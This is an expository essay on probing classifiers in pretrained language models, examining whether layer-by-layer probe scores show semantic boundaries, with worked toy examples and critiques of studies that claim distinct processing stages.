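# Probing tasks as evidence for semantic boundaries between layers in pretrained language models

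## Layers, hidden states and probes

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal vectors carry. A researcher runs sentences through a pretrained language model, one already trained on large amounts of text, and saves the vectors it computes. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from those vectors, such as whether a word is a noun, who did what to whom, or what an article is about. A language model computes its vectors in a series of layers, so researchers usually train one probe for each layer and compare the scores.

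Early studies found properties of a word and its neighbours in the lower layers and properties of longer stretches of text in the higher ones. Some researchers concluded that a network has a boundary at a particular layer, where it switches from processing words to processing meaning. Others think meaning builds up gradually, without a boundary, and a third group thinks probe scores cannot show where meaning is located. Judging between these views requires knowing what a layer does to a sentence and what a probe's score measures.

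### What a layer does to a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Each token starts with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, from a fixed lookup table. These vectors are the word embeddings, or layer 0. A token has the same layer-0 vector in every sentence, so the noun "bear" and the verb "bear" share one embedding even though their meanings are unrelated (Li 2022, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*).

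The layers proper start at layer 1, and each has two parts. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each token's vector separately. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so it turns a ten-token sentence into 130 vectors, ten at layer 0 and ten at each of the 12 layers.

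BERT is an encoder, so its attention can draw on words on both sides of a token. GPT and Llama are decoders, which predict the next token and can attend only to the text up to the current position.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state at layer l and Fₗ is everything the layer computes. Applying the rule repeatedly from the first layer shows that a hidden state is the sum of the lookup vector and every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that it gives information a direct path from any layer to any later one. This matters for boundaries because the state at layer 7 is the whole state at layer 6 plus one update, so neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other by construction. An abrupt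 change from one layer to the next has to come from a single update, which is possible because an update can be large or can cancel something that an earlier layer added.

In November 2026, *GHC* (2026) still described this additive rule as the backbone of modern large language models, but some models depart from it. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that plain addition gives every earlier output a fixed weight of one, and describes a newer scheme, Attention Residuals, which builds each state as a learned weighted combination of earlier outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses this scheme and computes new weights for each token. In such a model, an earlier contribution can nearly vanish from one point to the next, which weakens the argument that neighbouring layers must look alike.

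### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without changing it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the probing of text slightly further back, to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors, followed by work on the hidden states of a translation system. Adi and colleagues extended probing to whole sentences in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), with tasks that apply to any model that turns a sentence into a vector.

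For a language model the procedure runs like this:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the following steps can change it.
2. Run labelled texts through it and save the hidden states at layer l.
3. Fit a classifier, softmax(Wh + b), that predicts the label from the hidden state h.
4. Score the classifier on texts that it did not see during fitting.
5. Start again with a new classifier at the next layer.

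In the formula, W is a table of weights with one row per label, and b holds one extra number per label. Multiplying the hidden state by W and adding b gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Fitting adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. With two labels and BERT-base's 768-number hidden states, W and b contain 1,538 values in total. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it.

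The probe curve plots the scores against layer number. To compare models of different length, researchers often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) trained linear probes on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models to predict which of five traits a statement concerns, using 60 statements from a personality questionnaire. Because they had so few statements, they fitted each probe on 59, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every statement. Probes can also track changes during training. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) fits a separate probe at every depth and at successive points in training.

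A probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe, the model and the data used for each, and probes can predict a fair amount even from the vectors of networks with random weights. Researchers therefore usually compare the score with simpler baselines and with results on control tasks, whose labels are arbitrary.

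### The word "bank" through three layers

A toy encoder with three layers, two numbers per vector and invented figures illustrates the whole procedure. The probe must distinguish the financial sense of "bank" from the river sense, and the table shows the hidden state of "bank" in four test sentences.

| Sentence | Sense | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her savings bank closed | finance | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.7, 0.8) |
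| The bank was slow to approve her loan | finance | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.2, 0.0) | (1.2, 0.5) | (1.7, 0.5) |
| The river bank flooded | river | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.2, −0.6) | (1.2, −0.8) | (1.7, −0.8) |
| The bank was muddy after the rain | river | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.2, 0.0) | (1.2, −0.5) | (1.7, −0.5) |
| Correct answers | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

At layer 0 all four vectors are identical, so any probe must give all four the same answer, and half the answers are wrong. If attention in layer 1 reaches only the adjacent words, "savings" and "river" make the vectors for their sentences differ. The second and fourth sentences both have "the" before "bank" and "was" after it, so their vectors stay equal and the probe gets one of them wrong. Layer 2 adds information from "loan" and "muddy". A probe at this layer might weight the vector's second number by 3 for finance and by −3 for river. For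 the loan sentence the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, which softmax turns into a probability of about 95% for finance. Layer 3 adds the same update to every sentence, which changes the vectors but not the probe's accuracy.

This curve starts flat partly because of the choice of test sentences. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) models the lookup vector of "bank" as roughly an average of its sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs. The layer-0 vector contains no information about the rest of the sentence, but a probe can still learn to always predict the more common sense. If 90% of the uses in a test set are financial, the probe reaches 90% accuracy at layer 0, which leaves later layers little room to improve.

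*ICA Lens* (2026) follows four uses of "bank" through GPT-2 Small, a decoder, by splitting each hidden state into components with readable labels. For one use that means a river's edge, "Water" is absent from the listed components at layer 6 but present at layer 8. Another river-edge use occurs in the phrase "a bank of earth holding the river in place". The words that settle the sense come after "bank", so a decoder can't use them when it processes that token. The components listed for it at layer 8 include "Financial" and "Place, Building" but not "Water". A word-sense probe on that token would probably do badly at any depth, because of the model's reading direction rather than its layers.

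### Linear probes, larger probes and pooling

The classifier softmax(Wh + b) is a linear probe, so it can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. Suppose instead that "bank" were financial whenever its two numbers had the same sign, and a river edge otherwise. No weighted sum separates those cases, but a small neural network with one hidden layer can. Belinkov reports an ongoing disagreement over which kind of probe to use. Some researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe may learn to compute something that the model never uses. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the vector holds.

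The two sides are measuring different quantities. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a picture of a lion with a print-out of raw data that contains at least as much information, though only the picture would help a person recognize the lion in time. In information theory, processing cannot add information about the input, so a sentence's hidden states, taken together, cannot hold more of it at layer 10 than at layer 1. A linear probe's score can still rise because later layers put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. For a single token, the score can also rise simply because attention brings in information from elsewhere in the sentence, as it did for "loan" above.

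Probes also differ in how much text they label at once. Token-level probing predicts a property of one word or phrase, such as its part of speech or its sense. Sentence-level probing needs a single vector for the whole sentence, which pooling produces. One can average the tokens' vectors, take the largest value in each dimension, or use one token's vector. Harada and Hamada use the last token, a natural choice in a decoder because only that token's vector is computed from the whole sentence. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, use a special token at the start of the input.

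The way hidden states are pooled into one vector can greatly affect probing accuracy, even in an untrained network. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) tested recurrent networks, the generation before transformers, on whether a random word in a sentence had been swapped for another. Guessing gives 50%. An untrained network scored 51.1% with its last state and 73.3% with the largest value in each dimension across all states. Since no training was involved, the 22-point difference comes from pooling.

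### Which tasks count as semantic

Linguists divide the study of sentences into syntax, which concerns well-formed phrases and their structure, and semantics, which concerns how meaning arises from that structure. Li adds that many phenomena involve both. Probing researchers rarely start from such a definition. They start from datasets that already have labels, and the ones they most often call semantic are these:

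- Semantic roles: in "Mary pushed John", Mary is the one pushing and John the one pushed.
- Coreference: whether "Obama" and "the former president" refer to the same person.
- Entity types: whether "Disney" is a person, a place or an organisation.
- Word sense: which "bank" a sentence is about.
- Topic: what a whole text is about.

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the edge-probing suite, one of two collections of tasks that have shaped the field. It contains eight kinds of task in which the probe labels one phrase or the link between two phrases. To label "strawberry ice cream" as the thing eaten, the probe receives the vectors of "eat" and of those three words and pools only within each phrase, so anything it picks up about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. The probe was a small two-layer neural network.

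The other collection, by Conneau and colleagues, is part of the SentEval toolkit and works on whole sentences. It has ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. Two concern the surface of the sentence (its length and which words it contains) and three concern syntax. The remaining five are labelled "semantic": the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, whether its object is singular or plural, the swapped-word test, and a test of whether two clauses have changed places.

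A grammarian would call tense and number morphology, since English marks them mostly through the forms of words. Conneau and colleagues class them as semantic because a model that treats words as indivisible units has no access to an ending like "-ed", so it has to rely on what the sentence describes, for instance whether the event lies in the past. This reason is weaker for transformers, whose tokens can be pieces of words. Conneau and colleagues also concede that the line between syntactic and semantic tasks is "somewhat arbitrary". Zhu and colleagues, who reuse seven of the tasks, still keep tense, subject number and object number under semantics, but Tenney and colleagues list tense among the same suite's syntactic features.

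Judging by the scores, the tasks under the label seem to have little in common. The table compares probes' scores on context-free word vectors with their scores on a full network. The edge-probing rows give F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false answers, for BERT-base with all its layers mixed together. The SentEval rows give accuracy for a recurrent network that Conneau and colleagues trained to translate English into French.

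| Task | Suite | Context-free vectors | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types | edge probing | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Semantic roles | edge probing | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Coreference | edge probing | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Relation between two phrases | edge probing | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| Verb tense | SentEval | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | SentEval | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| Swapped word | SentEval | 54.2 | 73.2 |
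| Swapped clauses | SentEval | 54.8 | 75.4 |

Context barely improves the prediction of tense. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so an average over the words is enough to predict it. On the swapped-word task, accuracy without context is close to chance. A researcher who averages a transformer's vectors at each layer will therefore probably find semantics at layer 0 if they test for it with tense, and higher up if they use the swapped-word task.

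The same problem occurs within single tasks. Tenney and colleagues split semantic roles into core roles, roughly who acted and who was acted upon, and the rest, such as purpose or cause. For ELMo, a recurrent model, context raised the score by 19.0 points on core roles and 8.8 on the others, and they note that core roles are closely tied to syntax. Much of the improvement on a semantic task may therefore come from better encoding of grammar. Their relation task has a different weakness, because a word like "caused" is nearly enough to identify the relation. Adding information about which words the sentence contained to the context-free probe recovered more than 70% of ELMo's advantage.

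By a relative depth of about 0.2, Harada and Hamada's probes could identify which personality trait a statement described, and their scores stayed high to the last layer. Earlier studies of personality in language models had placed it in the middle and upper layers. Harada and Hamada attributed the difference mainly to the task. They asked which trait a sentence was about, whereas the earlier studies looked at models producing text in the manner of a given personality.

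## How a boundary between layers is read from probe scores

Each probe gives a score for one layer, and researchers infer a boundary from the scores of many layers. Those who report a boundary often make four claims at once, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Some layers score higher than others | The difference is larger than noise would produce | Many layers score about as well as the best one |
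| The score changes abruptly between two adjacent layers | Nearly all the gain falls in one step, and a curve with a jump predicts new scores better than a smooth curve | The gain spreads over several layers |
| The change is in semantic content | Semantic tasks jump at that layer and grammar tasks do not | A classifier that sees only the words does as well, or every task jumps there |
| The same change occurs in other models | Separately trained models jump at a similar relative depth | Other models jump elsewhere or not at all |

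A claim in the table can be true even if the ones below it are false. For example, probe accuracy can rise a great deal from the first layer to the ninth without jumping between any two adjacent layers, and a jump can come from grammar rather than meaning.

### A 12-layer example

Suppose a model has 12 layers and the probing task has two equally common labels, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The probes score as follows:

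| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .55 | .58 | .62 | .68 | .75 | .79 | .82 | .84 | .86 | .85 | .84 | .82 |
| Gain | – | .03 | .04 | .06 | .07 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .02 | −.01 | −.01 | −.02 |

Researchers commonly use four rules to turn such a curve into a position. In the formulas, aₗ is the accuracy at layer ℓ.

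**Peak depth** is the layer with the highest accuracy, argmaxₗ aₗ. Here it is layer 9, one point ahead of layer 10. A lead that small means little, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect by choosing the best layer on two thirds of the data and scoring it on the rest. The uncorrected peak score overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 on average, depending on the task.

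Probe scores can also be nearly flat around the peak. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reach a perfect score at several late layers on one dataset, so choosing one as the peak is arbitrary. For one of the five properties probed in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the one-standard-deviation range of layers around the peak covers nearly the whole network. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) therefore also looked for layers that scored within 0.01 of the best. When decoders answered multiple-choice questions, the best layer was in the first third of the network only 45.8% of the time, but some layer in that third always scored within 0.01 of the best.

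**The steepest step** is the largest gain over the previous layer, argmaxₗ (aₗ − aₗ₋₁). In the example it falls between layers 4 and 5. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argued for measuring gains because a high score at layer 9 may mostly reflect information already present in much earlier layers. They probed BERT models in seven languages on four grammar tasks. Scores peaked on average between layers 3.6 and 6.7, depending on the task, but the largest gains fell between layers 1.3 and 2.3. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also plots gains rather than raw scores. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, divide each change by the earlier score and combine it with two measures that do not use probes, but the resulting boundaries mostly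 shifted far when they resampled the data.

A threshold rule picks the first layer that reaches a chosen score, min{ℓ : aₗ ≥ τ}. In the example, a τ of 0.817, which is 95% of the peak, gives layer 7, and a τ of 90% of the peak gives layer 6. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.90, which no layer in the example reaches.

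**The accuracy-weighted mean layer** averages the layer numbers and gives more weight to layers with higher accuracy:

mean layer = Σ ℓ·aₗ / Σ aₗ

In the example, this is 62.56 / 9.00, or about 7.0. A flat curve would give 6.5, the average of the numbers 1 to 12.

The four rules therefore put the position anywhere from the step between layers 4 and 5 to layer 9. The threshold and the mean both give layer 7, but this is a coincidence, since a slightly different threshold would give another layer. None of the rules shows an abrupt change, as the steepest step is 0.07 and the one before it is 0.06. With 1,000 test sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so a fresh sample could easily put the steepest step one layer earlier.

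### How threshold rules go wrong

Threshold rules are often used to find the onset of a signal, meaning the first layer where a probe beats chance. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested such a rule on artificial data with a known onset. They generated random vectors for 65 stages to stand in for layers, made neighbouring stages resemble each other as a transformer's layers do, and added a weak signal that started at stage 20. The rule required three consecutive stages above the level that noise produces, to guard against flukes, but it still reported an onset at stage 1.

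The safeguard failed because of that resemblance. Noise that raises the score at one layer probably raises it at the next two as well, so three high scores in a row are weaker evidence than they look. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues required five, the rule gave exactly stage 20. They then tested a real protein-structure model with shuffled labels, which removed any true signal. The three-stage rule still gave an onset in 12 to 17% of cases, and the five-stage rule in 4 to 7%, close to the intended 5%.

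The spacing of the probed layers also affects where a boundary appears. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, first probed five Qwen2.5 models at five depths, and every onset fell at 25, 50 or 75% of the network's depth. When they probed 21 depths, most onsets for factual questions moved to 5%. A coarse grid can also make a gradual rise look like a jump because it skips the layers in between.

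### Why a mean layer cannot show a boundary

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) report both peak depth and accuracy-weighted mean depth. Their probes classify a pair of words as synonyms, opposites, a word and a more general term ("dog" and "animal"), a word and a more specific one ("dog" and "beagle"), or unrelated. They probed Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The mean fell at a relative depth of about 0.5 for every relation in every model. The peaks varied without a consistent order and had wide bootstrap intervals. They concluded that no particular layers specialize in these relations.

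The unstable peaks support that conclusion, but the means add little, because the formula gives a mean near the middle layers for almost any curve. Even a useless probe has an accuracy well above zero, so every layer gets substantial weight. With two equally common labels and accuracies between 0.50 and 1.00, the mean layer of a 12-layer model has to fall between about 5.5 and 7.5. Subtracting the 0.50 accuracy expected from guessing moves the example's mean from 7.0 to 7.9.

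A mean also discards the shape of the curve. Compare the example with a second invented model that scores 0.57 at layers 1 to 4 and 0.84 at layers 5 to 12:

| Measure | Gradual curve | Step curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy-weighted mean layer | 6.95 | 6.98 |
| Steepest step | 4 to 5 (+0.07) | 4 to 5 (+0.27) |
| Share of the total rise in that step | 23% | 100% |
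| First layer at 95% of the peak | 7 | 5 |
| Peak | 9 | 5 to 12, tied |

The two curves have nearly identical means and are steepest at the same place, but they differ in the share of the rise that occurs in a single step.

A mean is still a reasonable summary when the curves are smooth and the question is which one rises later. It uses every layer, so a single noisy score barely moves it. The mean works less well when a curve changes direction. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on several kinds of semantic task rise, fall in the middle layers and recover near the top. The mean for such a curve can fall in the layers where scores dip. Measures based on cumulative scores or learned mixing weights also average over layers, so they, like the mean, cannot show a jump.

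### Testing a step against a slope

In a step-shaped curve, scores stay low and flat up to some layer, rise suddenly, and then stay high and flat. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a curve close to this. It uses probes on the layers of a robot-control model built on Gemma to predict how far the robot has got with its task. Layers 0 to 4 carry almost no signal. The score rises around layers 5 and 6, then stays roughly level until it drops at the last layer, 17.

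Other curves change slope sharply instead of jumping. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the multiple-choice accuracy of large models stays mostly flat until about 40 to 60% of the way through the layers and then climbs steeply.

To test for a step, one fits a curve with a jump and a curve without a jump, then checks which predicts the scores better. The table shows this comparison for the 12-layer example. The typical miss is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and actual accuracies, in percentage points.

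| Fitted shape | Adjustable numbers | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 4.6 |
| Two flat levels with a jump between layers 4 and 5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Parabola | 3 | 1.6 |
| Two straight lines that meet at a corner | 4 | 1.1 |
| S-curve | 4 | 1.0 |

The parabola has as many adjustable parameters as the jump and less than half the error. A researcher who compared the jump only with the straight line would report a boundary, because the jump fits better than the line. The S-curve and the cornered line fit almost equally well, so twelve scores are too few to determine whether the curve bends smoothly or has a corner. The best-fitting corner is between layers 7 and 8, where the curve levels off and accuracy barely changes.

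Fitting joined straight lines to scores always produces a joint, even when the scores change smoothly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three joined lines to scores that change during training, and takes the first joint as the moment when an ability emerges. This is sensible there because the scores visibly stagnate, jump and level off.

The S-curve has the advantage that it includes both gradual and abrupt rises. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, uses this form:

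f(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here y_min and y_max are the levels before and after the rise, ℓ₀ is its midpoint, and β is its steepness. The number of layers between 10% and 90% of the rise is ln(81)/β, or about 4.39/β. In the 12-layer example, the best-fitting β is about 0.85, so the rise takes roughly five layers. When β is above 4.39, most of the rise fits between two adjacent layers, and these values of β can hardly be distinguished using scores from whole layers.

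Rahbar fitted S-curves to probe scores from 12 models and compared each with a straight line and a true step, using AICc, a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Rahbar treated the data as compatible with either a step or a gradual rise unless the step's AICc was better by at least 4. In 23% of the fits, the steepness parameter β hit its maximum allowed value of 300. Many of these fits came from inputs with most words masked, where the probes scored near chance. A nearly flat, noisy curve can therefore produce the steepest fit, so a steepness value means little unless the rise is large.

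The misses in the table are measured on the same twelve scores used to fit the curves, which favours shapes with more adjustable parameters. A fairer comparison would fit each shape to the accuracies from half of the test sentences and measure the misses on the accuracies from the other half.

Holding out layers instead of sentences can give the wrong number of boundaries. Pein and Shah (2021), in *Cross-validation for change-point regression*, studied data with sudden jumps, using the odd-numbered points to predict the even-numbered ones and the reverse. This can predict the first point after a jump from points before the jump. In the step curve above, predicting layer 5 from layer 4 gives an error of 27 points, which, once squared, outweighs hundreds of ordinary one-point errors. Pein and Shah showed that this can lead to too few jumps or too many, even when the jumps are easy to see. They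 recommend using absolute instead of squared errors, or changing the held-out sets to avoid the points that cause these large errors.

### From a step to a semantic boundary in many models

Even if a curve passes this test, the jump may have nothing to do with meaning. One check is to run the same test on grammar tasks and on simple properties such as sentence length. If those scores all jump at the same layer too, the change is probably general, for example in how easily a linear probe can read the vectors.

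Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only which words the text contains. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model answered a question, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. On average, the probes first beat chance at about 7% of the model's depth for factual questions and about 28% for reasoning problems. At this onset layer, the probe did not beat a word-based classifier in 12 of 24 cases, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. The early onsets may therefore reflect the wording of the questions rather than when the model works something out.

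Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes sorted exam-style questions into six levels of difficulty, from recalling facts to creating something new. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, and a word-based classifier reached 73%, so wording alone covers about three quarters of the distance from chance to their 90% threshold. The probes do pick up something more, but the layer where they cross 90% isn't necessarily where the model starts to represent difficulty.

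Agreement between models is also easy to overstate. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truthfulness on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and the best layer was always between 64 and 80% of depth. Smooth curves could produce such a consistent peak within one family of models. To show a shared boundary, each model would first have to pass the step test on its own. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that their four models crossed 90% at layer 2 of 36 (Qwen), 4 of 32 (Llama), 11 of 34 (Gemma) and 4 of 32 (DeepSeek), and they caution against treating these layers as a universal boundary. Even the match between Llama and DeepSeek is weak evidence, because the DeepSeek model was made from a Llama model.

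## The view that layers divide into distinct semantic stages

Some researchers hold that a language model's layers form three consecutive blocks, which mainly handle different things: the lowest handles words and grammar, the middle one handles relations between sentences, and the top one handles the topic and style of the whole text. This is plausible because each layer works on what earlier layers have computed, and a model probably has to determine what a sentence's words mean before it can use the sentence to work out what an article is about.

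If grammar becomes decodable in earlier layers than topic, that supports an order, which is a weaker claim than distinct stages. The same order can appear even if both probing scores rise slowly across the whole network. Distinct stages also require a boundary, where one kind of content takes over from another within a layer or two.

### Ten probing tasks on BERT and RoBERTa

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) make a much-cited case for this view in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They ran the ten SentEval tasks of Conneau and colleagues on every layer of BERT-base. Each probe used a single vector per sentence, the hidden state of the special token that starts BERT's input. They concluded that BERT encodes surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics in the higher layers.

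Some of Jawahar and colleagues' results fit distinct stages better than a simple ordering of layers, because low-level content fades as higher-level content appears. Probes predicted sentence length with 96.2% accuracy at layer 3 but only 69.5% at layer 12. A BERT with random weights still reached 90.9% at layer 12, so training seems to make the upper layers lose this information. Information about phrase types also fades. Jawahar and colleagues grouped vectors for a few thousand phrases into ten clusters and measured how well the clusters matched types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12.

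They also found that harder cases of subject-verb agreement need deeper layers. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", and the singular noun "cabinet" is a distraction. Without distracting nouns, a probe predicted the verb's number with a score of 90.9 at layer 1 and 95.7 at layer 8. With two distracting nouns, it scored 23.2 at layer 1 and 58.7 at layer 8, its best layer.

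Teo and Nguyen (2025) repeated the ten tasks in *MoLEx* on RoBERTa-base, a BERT variant with an improved training recipe. They report the same order as in BERT, except that RoBERTa's last layer does well on almost every task. The table shows the best layer for each task, with its accuracy in brackets. Both models have 12 layers, numbered from 1.

| Task | Label | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
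| Sentence length | surface | 3 (96.2) | 1 (91.5) |
| Which word occurs | surface | 4 (69.8) | 12 (18.3) |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 6 (41.3) | 1 (32.0) |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 (84.1) | 12 (60.3) |
| Swapped neighbouring words | syntactic | 9 (87.0) | 12 (85.3) |
| Verb tense | semantic | 9 (90.0) | 12 (87.6) |
| Subject number | semantic | 6 (88.1) | 12 (82.9) |
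| Object number | semantic | 7 (82.2) | 7 (81.5) |
| Word replaced by another | semantic | 12 (65.2) | 9 (65.0) |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 9 (78.7) | 12 (66.6) |

On average the order holds in both models. The surface, syntactic and semantic tasks peak at mean layers of 3.5, 7.3 and 8.6 in BERT, and 6.5, 8.3 and 10.4 in RoBERTa. But the individual tasks overlap so much that no layer separates the groups. In BERT, subject number, a semantic task, peaks at layer 6, three layers before the syntactic task of detecting swapped neighbouring words. In RoBERTa, six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, peak at the last layer.

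The order also changes if one measures BERT's lead over the random-weight network instead of its raw accuracy, and the syntactic and semantic tasks no longer separate. The three syntactic tasks then peak at layer 6, layer 9, and layers 9 and 10 in a tie. Among the semantic tasks, tense, subject number and swapped clauses peak at layer 9, and object number peaks at layer 1.

The layer with the highest score is a poor guide to boundaries here, because the curves are flat near their peaks. BERT's tense score stays within half a point of its best value from layer 5 to layer 12. For four of the five semantic tasks, BERT's largest gain between neighbouring layers comes between layers 1 and 2. Two of the three syntactic tasks make their largest gain later, between layers 3 and 4 or between layers 4 and 5. If the largest gains marked the boundaries, semantics would mostly come before syntax. Part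 of the early gain probably comes from probing the starting token. Its vector is the same for every sentence at layer 0, so any information it holds about the sentence has to arrive through attention, and much of it arrives in the first layers.

RoBERTa's scores change abruptly between its fourth and fifth layers. The score on the task with a replaced word rises by 9.1 points, 60% of its total rise, and the score on the task with swapped clauses rises by 7.7 points. The score for the sequence of top-level phrases, a syntactic task, rises by 24.9 points at the same step, though a researcher who plotted only the semantic tasks could reasonably report a boundary there. Before the jump, the score on swapped clauses had dropped to exactly 50%, the level of guessing, for three layers in a row. The starting token seems to hold little about the sentence's structure in those layers and to recover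 it at the fifth. The probes read only this token, so other tokens may have held the structure all along.

### How Zhang and Dong look for boundaries

Zhang and Dong (2025), in *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment*, go further than an order of tasks. They claim that transformers in general have three stages with two boundaries, and they give an algorithm for finding them. They call the stages local, intermediate and global, and assign probing tasks to each:

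| Stage | Content | Probing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Word choice, phrases, fine-grained syntax | Parts of speech, grammatical dependencies |
| Intermediate | Relations and transitions between sentences | Relations to the next sentence or paragraph |
| Global | Topic, style, structure of the whole text | Topic, genre |

The study examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, an encoder–decoder model that processes its input with one stack of layers and generates its output with another. The data consisted of 20,000 documents averaging about 300 tokens. A third came from the Brown corpus, which covers 15 genres of written English, and a third from Reuters news. GPT-2 generated the remaining third in the style of academic writing, which is a questionable choice because the model may process its own output differently from human text.

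The algorithm combines three measurements:

1. For each layer, compute the attention span Sₗ, the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. Then take the change to the next layer, ΔSₗ = Sₗ₊₁ − Sₗ.
2. For every pair of layers, estimate the mutual information, which is how much the vectors at one layer reveal about those at the other. Call the change at layer l ΔIₗ.
3. For every layer and every task t, train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Then take the change in its accuracy, ∇Pₗᵗ = Pₗ₊₁ᵗ − Pₗᵗ.
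4. Add the changes into a boundary score, Bₗ = αΔSₗ + βΔIₗ + γ Σₜ wₜ∇Pₗᵗ, where α is 0.4, β is 0.4, γ is 0.2 and wₜ is a weight for each task.
5. Take the two layers with the highest boundary scores as the two boundaries.

They then smooth the result and use five-fold cross-validation to check its stability. This gives the following stages:

| Model | Local | Intermediate | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
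| GPT-2 | 0–2 | 3–8 | 9–12 |
| BERT | 0–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 |
| RoBERTa | 0–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 |
| T5 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |

GPT-2's boundaries lie between layers 2 and 3 and between layers 8 and 9. BERT's lie between layers 4 and 5 and between layers 8 and 9. When Zhang and Dong changed the dataset or input length, or added noise, the boundaries moved by a standard deviation of less than half a layer. In their later work with Xu on eight larger models, the boundaries were much less stable.

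### Why the algorithm always finds three stages

Step 5 returns two boundaries for any model with at least three layers. Perfectly even growth would still produce two highest scores once the measurements contained a little noise. In the invented 12-layer curve that rose gradually from 0.55 to 0.86, the two largest gains are between layers 3 and 4 and between layers 4 and 5, so the rule would make layer 4 an intermediate stage by itself. To test whether stages exist, the algorithm would need to be able to return other numbers of boundaries, including zero.

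The reported stability doesn't solve this, because a gradual curve also has a steepest step, and anyone who measures the curve precisely will find that step in nearly the same place every time.

The appendix is also inconsistent about the weights. The algorithm gives probes a weight of 0.2 and mutual information 0.4, but an earlier passage gives probes 0.4 and mutual information 0.2. Swapping the weights in the sum can change which layers score highest.

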